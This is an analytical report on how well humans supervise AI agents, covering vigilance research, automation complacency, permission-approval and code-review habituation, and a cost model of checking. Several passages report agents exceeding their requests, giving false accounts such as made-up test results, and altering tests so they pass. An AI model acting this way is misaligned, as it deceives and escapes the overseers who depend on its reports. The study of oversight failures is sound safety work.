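Experience doesn't seem to protect people. The shift was not reliably different for radiologists and security officers than for beginners. We would expect this if the effect comes from knowing that targets are rare, since professionals know that better than beginners do.

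### Feedback can make it worse

Feedback helps people learn to recognise errors, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer also enlarged the shift in criterion. If 2% of pictures contain a target, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People who get no feedback have to guess how common targets are, and may wonder whether they are missing some. In three recent experiments on realistic tasks, including spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the shift appeared only with feedback or was much larger with it.

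Supervisors of AI agents rarely get feedback on every piece of work, so the effect could be weaker for them than for most laboratory volunteers. But the feedback they do get leaves out most of the errors they miss. Most of the experiments didn't test this kind of partial feedback, because they compared full feedback with none. Caruso and colleagues do describe a mammography experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a problem. Feedback that hides misses would presumably make people less ready to report one.

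### Is it wrong to look less?

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that people in Minneapolis shouldn't spend much energy looking for lions. The same goes for looking for errors in very reliable work. Suppose the share of work containing errors falls from 5% to 1% for Reviewer A's agents in the earlier example, while the stakes stay the same and A follows the standard rule for the best threshold.

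| Per 1,000 pieces of work | 5% contain errors | 1% contain errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 53% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Errors missed | 10 | 5 |
| Correct pieces stopped | 95 | 20 |

A now catches barely half of the errors, as the rule recommends, yet fewer errors get through than before.

The rule assumes that A knows how common errors are and what each one costs. Both assumptions are doubtful when there are many kinds of error. In the phone game *Airport Scanner*, for example, players search simulated luggage for forbidden items. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from the game and found that players were very bad at spotting the rarest items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the 30 rarest, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

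Players missed the rarest items even though half of the bags in the game contained something forbidden, which gave them good reason to search carefully. Some players may have seen those items too few times to know what they looked like, which would be a gap in skill and not just a strict threshold for reporting. Similarly, a steady supply of ordinary mistakes, such as failing tests and clumsy wording, does little to help a supervisor catch a kind of error that turns up once a year. If that error is also the most harmful one, a threshold that suits the average mistake will be much too strict for it.

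### Automation that usually works

The people in these search experiments looked at every picture, but a supervisor with several agents can also miss an error because they are looking at something else. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) used a simple flight simulation to test for complacency, which means checking automation too little.

Each of 24 adults had three jobs at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the right level, and were responsible for four gauges that sometimes drifted out of range. A computer watched the gauges and corrected most of the faults. When it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch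 whatever it missed.

Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. For some people, the computer caught 14 in every block, and for others it caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

Everyone was about equally good at spotting faults by hand, and in the first block with the computer, the difference between the steady and alternating conditions was too small to distinguish from chance. From the second block on, people with the alternating computer caught a clearly larger share of the faults it missed. Their hit rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the hit rate of people with a steady computer stayed low. When the researchers switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, people used to a steady one improved but still did worse than the others.

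Surprisingly, it made no clear difference whether the steady computer missed two or seven faults in each block. These groups were small, so the experiment might not have detected a moderate difference. But people stopped watching the computer closely even when it missed seven faults out of 16, which is a terrible rate. They seem to have settled on a routine early and kept to it because the computer's behaviour never changed enough to make them reconsider.

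They also had little reason to reconsider, because no message told them about the faults they had missed. A gauge returned to normal at once when a person pressed the right key, and the simulation corrected any unnoticed fault after ten seconds.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported that the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes. People who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. An earlier experiment with a simulated air traffic monitoring task also found no evidence that computer assistance made people less efficient at detecting conflicts.

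The likely reason is that people become complacent about monitoring only when they have other tasks to attend to. A person with only four gauges to watch gains nothing by ignoring them. If that person must also handle a joystick and fuel pumps, every glance at the gauges takes time from a task that visibly suffers. Someone who supervises several agents is always in this position, because checking one agent takes time from the others. An agent that asks a question or stops with an error will get the supervisor's attention before one that is confidently doing the wrong thing without asking for help.

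In a 2010 review of research on complacency, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. For example, experienced air traffic controllers missed conflicts when their prediction tool failed. This makes sense if complacency is a way of dividing attention, because people who practice more with reliable automation mostly learn that it rarely fails. The conclusion about simple practice does not extend to training that exposes people to failures.

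### When ignoring an agent is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal observer would check the automation and show that people checked it less often.

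Suppose a supervisor has two agents that each finish 30 pieces of work an hour, and has time to check only 30 of the 60. One agent makes an error in 10% of its work and the other in 1%. If the supervisor divides the checks equally and recognises every error they see, they will catch half of the errors on average. If they check only the less reliable agent, they will catch 91% (3 of every 3.3). A researcher who looked only at the more reliable agent would record a hit rate of zero and might call the supervisor complacent, although ignoring that agent was the better choice.

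This is a good objection to the word "complacency", and it applies to the gauge experiment, which did not establish how often people should have looked. But two of its results are hard to explain as sensible neglect. People should have watched the computer that missed seven faults much more closely than the one that missed two, and there was no sign that they did. The people with the alternating computer also caught far more failures without performing detectably worse with the joystick or the fuel, so the others could apparently have checked the gauges more without harming their other work.

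Ignoring the reliable agent completely is also a bad idea over a longer period, because its error rate may rise after an update or when it gets a new kind of task, and a supervisor who never opens its work has no way to find out. A few checks each day would slightly reduce detection elsewhere but keep the supervisor's estimate of 1% up to date. Errors also differ in importance. If the reliable agent handles payments and the other drafts internal memos, the supervisor should probably check the payments first.

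### Letting the automation decide

The gauge computer took over a simple job. Other automation also takes over judgment, and how much it takes over seems to affect how well people cope when it fails. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared degrees of automation, from systems that only gather or interpret information to systems that choose and carry out an action. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise its finding that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but that people did worse when the automation failed and knew less about what was happening. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

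Across the experiments, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 when everything worked and −0.34 after a failure. The benefit was better established than the harm, because only nine of the 18 experiments tested people after a failure, and the harm appeared in five of those.

The harm was greatest when the automation went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. A coding agent makes this change when it stops suggesting possible causes of a bug and starts picking a fix. The supervisor, who would have had to understand the bug to choose a fix, can now approve one without understanding it. But this finding rests on six experiments at most, and asking the agent for two options doesn't ensure that the supervisor understands the bug, because they can pick one without much thought.

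Most participants in the meta-analysis were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator and got a different result. Crews with more automation had better situation awareness, and the researchers saw no harm to the crews' performance when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

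Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The automation helped crews follow a procedure, and it kept working when a valve in the plant broke. More help from working automation should not make it harder to deal with a broken valve. In addition, the measure of situation awareness tested whether crews knew which readings were important, which is different from knowing what those readings were at the time. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have been too small to detect the harm.

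Their criticism of the failure is convincing, because a supervisor of AI agents mostly needs to know what happens when the agent itself is wrong, and the valve failure doesn't show that. The crews' results do suggest that experts with good tools can stay well informed while automation does more of the work, at least when the tools are right. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question how far the lumberjack effect applies to real workplaces.

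### Adding agents as they improve

Even a supervisor with none of these weaknesses would miss more errors with more agents, because some errors would appear and disappear between checks. Suppose the supervisor checks each agent in turn for one minute, and a harmful action is visible for two minutes before it takes effect. With three agents, the supervisor always sees the action in time. The table shows the highest possible hit rate with more agents, and the effect of learning to check an agent in half a minute.

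| Agents | One minute per look | Half a minute per look |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% | 83% |
| 12 | 25% | 42% |

Practice therefore helps a great deal if the number of agents stays the same. But a supervisor who becomes twice as fast and then goes from six agents to twelve ends up with a hit rate of 42%, down from the original 50%. These figures also assume that the supervisor recognises every error they see, even if they look for half a minute instead of a whole one.

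Supervisors may also have less time to catch an error. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that when agents delegate work to other agents, less time passes between a failure and its consequences. If the harmful action in the example were visible for only one minute, the highest possible hit rate for a supervisor checking six agents for one minute each would fall from 50% to 33%.

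Better agents make errors rarer, and they produce long runs of correct work that make checking seem pointless. If 5% of pieces contain an error, a supervisor has an 8% chance of seeing 50 correct pieces in a row. If only 1% do, the chance is 61%. A supervisor who has just approved 50 correct pieces will expect the next one to be correct too, and is usually right. Adding agents does not by itself make errors rarer, since twice as much work of the same quality contains twice as many errors.

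Companies are likely to respond to better agents by giving each supervisor more of them. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and the supervisor goes from four agents to eight. The supervisor still receives the same number of errors every hour, but they are spread over twice as much work, and there is half as much time to examine each piece.

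## What changes as people gain experience with AI agents

A supervisor can see on a map or radar screen when a vehicle goes off course, but usually has to read or test a coding agent's work to find its mistakes. Findings about supervising vehicles therefore apply only partly to AI agents. Researchers and companies have begun to record how people's supervision of AI agents changes with practice.

### How AI agents differ from vehicles

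Many errors by AI agents are hard to spot because they look like sensible attempts to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program under development). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Neither command is wrong in itself, so the supervisor has to notice that the agent is doing more than the user asked.

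Supervisors can't rely on an agent to report its own errors either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to people's files. Among the reports of harm that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, acknowledged the harm in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. A drone's position report can also be wrong, but it comes from an instrument that doesn't help plan the mission.

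Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reported cases where this was known. The true share is probably lower, because people can't report harm they never notice.

Agents built on the same model can also make the same mistake. Suppose two agents do the same tasks separately, and each gets 5% wrong. Both will be wrong on 0.25% of tasks if their errors are independent, but on 5% if they always fail on the same ones. In the second case, the supervisor learns nothing from their agreement. Identical drones can share a fault too, but it is easy to notice six drones all drifting left, while six pieces of code with the same misunderstanding may just look consistent.

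### One dangerous command in a long session

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests, and reported an experiment on how well people answered them.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

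Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers also added little as a backup, catching only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through.

People also did worse later in the session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

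Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this drop comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command. If it appeared after a set amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 requests would have been the fastest clickers, and they might have missed it at the start as well. The drop also happened within a single session, so it is closer to a vigilance decrement than to the effect of months of practice.

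People may do better in their own work than the testers did, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not harm anything they cared about. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its product. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13.6%, but the hit rate in ordinary work would have to be several times higher to match the automated check.

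Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so it is unclear how much of the problem was poor discrimination and how much was a strict criterion. If they rejected 3%, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject requests in general, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, compared with 2.1 for both reviewers in the earlier example.

### Approving nearly everything

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic thinks many people approve requests without reading them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

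People are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. One likely reason is that a plan explains what the agent intends to do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

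Users may also reject a plan that would work because they prefer a different approach. So the 39% shows that they are willing to push back, but not that they catch a larger share of errors in plans than in commands.

Many users set up their tools to show them fewer permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those users, a hit rate based only on the requests they answered would be too high, because they never saw many of the agent's actions.

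People caught far more of the problems in an experiment where they were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise one simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 60% of these seven and only 6% of the necessary ones (d′ of about 1.8). Besides having more frequent problems, Yan's experiment differed from Anthropic's in describing each action in plain language, and many of the actions were easier to understand than a shell command.

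People most often approved actions that seemed plausible. Of the 34 people, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some people may have welcomed the call, so some of these approvals may not have been lapses of attention.

Fewer requests did not make people more careful. Yan had another 35 people first set rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but these people blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as the rule, and then said yes when asked. The number of requests therefore can't fully explain why people approve too much. Perhaps having rules in place made these people feel protected.

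Some developers say they have become less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved by default, while 48% said they read requests carefully. The true share who have become less careful may well be higher, since people don't always notice or admit this.

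Most of them also said that they adjust their attention to the risk. About 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. That would be a good use of limited attention, but 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so people who intend to look harder may often fail to do so.

### Reviewing agents' code for months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, for up to about six months. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews.

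The reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' pull requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. In most of the other reviews, they only left comments, without formally asking for a revision. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

The change looks larger when Yu and colleagues divide the reviews into tenths, from people's first reviews to their latest:

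| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The comparison between halves is better evidence because it sets each person's later reviews against their own earlier ones. The tenths pool everyone's reviews, so different people may dominate different tenths. If Yu and colleagues sorted reviews by their raw number, the latest tenth would come entirely from the busiest reviewers, who may have approved more from the start. A follow-up by Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, reports almost the same approval rates for the tenths, but only for the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. It also reports that the average reviewer's change between halves was 6.1 percentage points, a small effect by psychologists'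 usual standard.

In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of the agents' pull requests and 38% of those written by people for the same projects. By June, they approved the agents' work about 10 percentage points more often than people's. The first study found that approvals of human-written code fell, while the follow-up found no clear trend. Either way, the change was specific to agents, and reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone.

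The agents' code may have improved, but neither study measured its quality. The agents' developers released updates during 2025. If the share of acceptable pull requests had risen from 30% to 37%, reviewers whose standards had not changed would have produced the same increase in approvals. To find out whether standards had fallen, researchers would have to count the faults later found in approved code.

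Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of experience and time. They found that the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But each person's reviews accumulate over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers who also direct agents may have learned to give better instructions, in which case more experience would lead to better code even if the agents stayed the same.

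The fall in comments is also ambiguous, since it could reflect less inspection or better code. Yu and colleagues found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most, which they take as a sign of less inspection. But we would expect the same pattern if the code had improved, because better code needs fewer comments. The follow-up found that the remaining comments were about as long as before (roughly 17 or 18 words) and no less specific, so reviewers seem to have taken about as much care when they did comment.

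The typical pull request also waited longer for its review, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. People didn't necessarily spend longer reading, because a pull request could have sat in a queue for 13 hours before somebody approved it in a minute.

### From approving each step to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they have had. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. The paper also measures interruptions per turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

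Anthropic thinks that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners check every step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and someone with several agents has little choice but to work this way. Encouragingly, some people who stop approving each step still keep watching.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean that people catch more errors. A user who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing a request. Once the requests stop, interrupting is the only way to correct the agent before it finishes, so some of the new interruptions may replace refusals.

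People interrupt agents for many other reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the largest category, the user supplied missing technical information or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A supervisor who learns to cut off a slow agent sooner will interrupt more and get more done, without getting better at spotting faulty work.

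Interruptions increase only modestly with experience. Experienced users let about 91% of turns finish without interrupting, compared with 95% for beginners. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from the same data, that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

These figures also compare different people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may well have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step.

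How often people intervene also depends on the agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been just as watchful in December but intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes.

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where people can run the code, compare versions and review changes before releasing them. Anthropic expects that supervisors may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. If they move away just as fast, they could miss more errors than programmers do, because they can't test work such as a legal contract by running it.

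### Knowing the subject

Knowledge of the subject an agent is working on seems to help a lot, and it is different from experience with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at the task. An accountant who had never programmed in Python would count as an expert if they could say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the unusual case it got wrong.

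A session counted as a verified success if it achieved the user's goal and left solid evidence, such as passing tests. A session hit trouble if it showed clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts. Anthropic adjusted the comparison for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
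| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate. A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

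Part of this pattern may come from how Anthropic defined expertise. Claude rated users' expertise partly on what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it. A user who asks the agent to run a test therefore looks more expert, and a passing test also counts as evidence of success. The real benefit of expertise could be smaller than it appears in the table, but it is unlikely to be zero, because people who don't know what a correct result looks like will have trouble noticing errors.

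Experts also have more work to check per instruction. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. At 250 words a minute, the novice would need about two and a half minutes to read the output and the expert about 13. The study does not show whether experts caught a larger share of the errors. A session would count as a success if its code passed the tests, even if the code contained a fault that nobody had noticed.

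The study also compares sessions rather than following people as they learn, so it can't show whether using agents makes people more knowledgeable about a subject, or less so because the agent does the work they used to learn from.

### Shortcuts in checking finished work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked experienced developers how they check agents' work. They interviewed 17 people in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the company where the researchers themselves worked. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it was working. They reviewed the result afterwards, and commonly used four shortcuts:

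- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This fails when the agent departs from the plan. In 56 of the 290 cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent had not followed explicit instructions.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right. This can work well if the tests are good, but some agents in those 290 cases had changed the tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program.
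- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary or its explanation, and looked more closely only if something seemed odd. This works best for errors that look odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

Another developer gave the same instructions to two agents and felt more confident when the results were similar. That confidence is reasonable if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but much less so if they run on the same model or share the same gaps in training.

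The developers took shortcuts for practical reasons. They found it harder to read code they had not written, and there was a lot of it. When they asked an agent to fix one problem, it sometimes changed other parts of the code, so they felt they had to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody has time to check everything.

How closely developers checked an agent's work varied by person and task. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another said they reviewed an agent's changes to an old, complicated program more strictly than a person's. Several were happy to check much less when the agent was only building a prototype.

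Some of them had also learned from experience where to look. One said knowing what an agent usually gets wrong helped them decide how to guide it. Others had learned to be suspicious when an agent took unusually long, or when a session had lasted half an hour or more and the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. This knowledge could help supervisors catch a larger share of errors even as they read less, but interviews can't show whether it did.

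The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to check the result instead of monitoring the work live. Current agents often work for much longer, so reading a plan or skimming will probably reveal a smaller part of what happened.

### Mostly one agent at a time

Almost all of this evidence concerns people dealing with one agent at a time. Anthropic's testers answered one agent's requests, and Yan's participants supervised a single simulated assistant. The GitHub reviewers judged one pull request at a time, even if several agents had been working in parallel. Anthropic's usage data describe individual sessions, so they don't show how many other sessions a user had open when interrupting one or letting it continue.

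A few developers have described how supervising several agents differs from supervising one. One whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed used an agent that delegated parts of the work to other agents, and said of their activity that "you can't really perceive that". If one of those agents requests approval, a supervisor who doesn't know what instructions the agent received may not understand the request.

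The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment could also come sooner with several agents. If people tire mainly from answering requests, someone supervising three agents, each asking as often as a single agent does, would reach the fiftieth request in a third of the time. If the hours spent watching matter more, extra agents would make less difference. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly with one agent and with several, and vary how often each agent asks.

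## Whether rising output hides falling detection

Each time an agent needs attention, the supervisor checks what it has just done and decides what it should do next. Interaction time is the total time spent on both, so fan-out can rise because the supervisor decides faster or because the supervisor spends less time checking.

Suppose agents work alone for 12 minutes, and a novice then spends 3 minutes deciding and 3 minutes checking. The novice's fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is 12 ÷ 6 + 1, or 3. After months of practice, deciding takes 1.5 minutes and checking takes half a minute, so fan-out is 7. If checking still took 3 minutes, fan-out would be 12 ÷ 4.5 + 1, or about 3.7. The supervisor appears to have learned to handle four more agents, but faster decisions alone would have added less than one.

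A supervisor who has learned where to look can spend less time on each check and still catch the same share of errors, but few companies measure that share.

### Why the defect rate looks normal

Now suppose the agents improve over the same months, so the share of their work that contains an error falls from 10% to 5%, while the supervisor's hit rate falls from 60% to 20%. Each intervention yields one piece of work, and the supervisor fixes every error they catch. The last column shows the results if the same person checked as thoroughly as the novice.

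| | Novice | Experienced, short checks | Experienced, full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding + checking (min) | 3 + 3 | 1.5 + 0.5 | 1.5 + 3 |
| Fan-out | 3 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Pieces per hour | 10 | 30 | 13 |
| Agents' error rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Errors in delivered work | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Missed errors per hour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

The defect rate stays at 4% while output triples, so a manager who watches that rate sees nothing wrong, even though three times as many errors get through every hour. The agents' improvement would have halved the defect rate with full checks, but short checks offset it.

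The supervisor's rejection rate is even more misleading. The novice rejected 6% of the work (60% of the 10% that contained errors), and the experienced supervisor rejects 1% (20% of the 5% that contains errors). A manager who judges the agents by rejection rate will conclude that they have become six times as reliable, when they are only twice as reliable, and may give the supervisor even more agents.

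The company may want three times the work at the same quality. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests reporting the cost per missed error at which a faster way of working stops being worthwhile. Compared with full checks, short checks deliver about 17 more pieces and miss 0.93 more errors per hour. They are worthwhile if a missed error does less harm than about 18 pieces of work are worth. That may be true of internal memos, but it is unlikely for payment software.

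The short checks also put the company at greater risk if the agents get worse. If an update raises the error rate back to 10%, a supervisor who catches 20% of errors will miss 2.4 an hour, six times as many as the novice did, and 8% of the delivered work will contain errors.

### Three explanations for falling scrutiny

Yu and colleagues consider three reasons why reviewers might approve more of the agents' work as they gain experience. The first is justified trust, in which people check less because the agents have proved reliable. The second is overload, in which people have more work than they can check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of this, in which oversight becomes saturated faster than people can intervene, among the failures that concern AI safety researchers. The third is habituation, in which approving becomes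 a reflex after a long run of good results.

| | Justified trust | Overload | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Rise as agents improve | Rise when work piles up, fall when it clears | Rise with repetition, even if the work is no better |
| Comments | Fewer, because there are fewer faults | Fewer while busy | Fewer, even on faulty work |
| Interruptions | Fewer on routine work, as many on risky work | Fewer and later | Fewer |
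| Hit rate on serious errors | Holds up | Falls, then recovers when the load lifts | Falls even under a light load |

All three explanations predict more approvals and fewer comments, so the GitHub reviews described earlier do little to distinguish between them. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, arguing that reviewers who had come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as deeply as before. That doesn't follow, because someone with good reason to expect fewer errors also has good reason to spend less time looking for them.

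Other details in the same data help a little to explain the rise in approvals. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so the rise wasn't due to reviewers having less to read. Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval rates rose by 9 or 10 percentage points for each of the three main agents, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But the agents may all have improved over the same months. If reviewers were overloaded, a growing backlog should have pushed them towards approving, but late reviews were hardly more likely to be approvals. The average correlation was 0.08, which could easily be chance. Waiting time is also a crude measure of how busy a reviewer is.

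Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than beginners, which may be a sign that their trust is justified. But people whose trust is justified should also supervise the most difficult work most closely, and Anthropic found the opposite among companies that build their own agents on its models. A person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One innocent explanation is that complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step is impractical.

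The share of serious errors that supervisors catch is the best test, because it should hold up only if their trust is justified. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after answering many requests. The agent is very unlikely to have become that much safer within one session, and each tester supervised only one agent, so the most likely explanation is habituation or tiredness.

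Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a defect, such as a mishandled refund. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

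People found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Supervisors' confidence is therefore poor evidence that they are still catching errors. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

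The order of the tasks gives some evidence for habituation. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One correct result shouldn't restore much trust after a failure, so justified trust can't easily explain such a drop. However, the 11 attempts came from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

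Detection rose with practice in this experiment, from 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after people had seen how their earlier solutions had done. Beginner programmers caught 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but previous experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

When Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one described checking the work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that when they were busy, they might not even notice. The three explanations can all apply to the same person, who checks less because their trust is justified, uses the time saved to supervise more agents, and then has no time for longer checks when they are needed.

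Habituation explains the misses within a single session better than justified trust does. Justified trust could explain much of the rise in approvals over months, but nobody has measured hit rates for long enough to check. Overload has been tested least well, because almost everyone in these studies worked with one agent at a time.

### When checking less is rational

A check is worth making when

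error probability × chance of catching it × harm > cost of checking

Harm here means how much worse the consequences of an error are if the supervisor misses it than if they catch it. The novice's check takes 3 minutes and catches 60% of errors. The rarer errors become, the more harmful each one must be to justify the check.

| Share of work with an error | Harm above which a 3-minute check pays |
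|---|---|
| 10% | 50 minutes |
| 5% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.1% | 83 hours |

Checking one agent takes the supervisor's time and may leave other agents idle. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) also accounts for the burden that confirmation requests place on users. Engineers' models for scheduling inspections of railway tracks or drains leave out this burden.

Factories have long used a similar rule. The statistician W. Edwards Deming held that a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none. Baudin (2017) explains in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* that the choice depends on the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is higher than this ratio, the factory should inspect them all; otherwise, it should inspect none.

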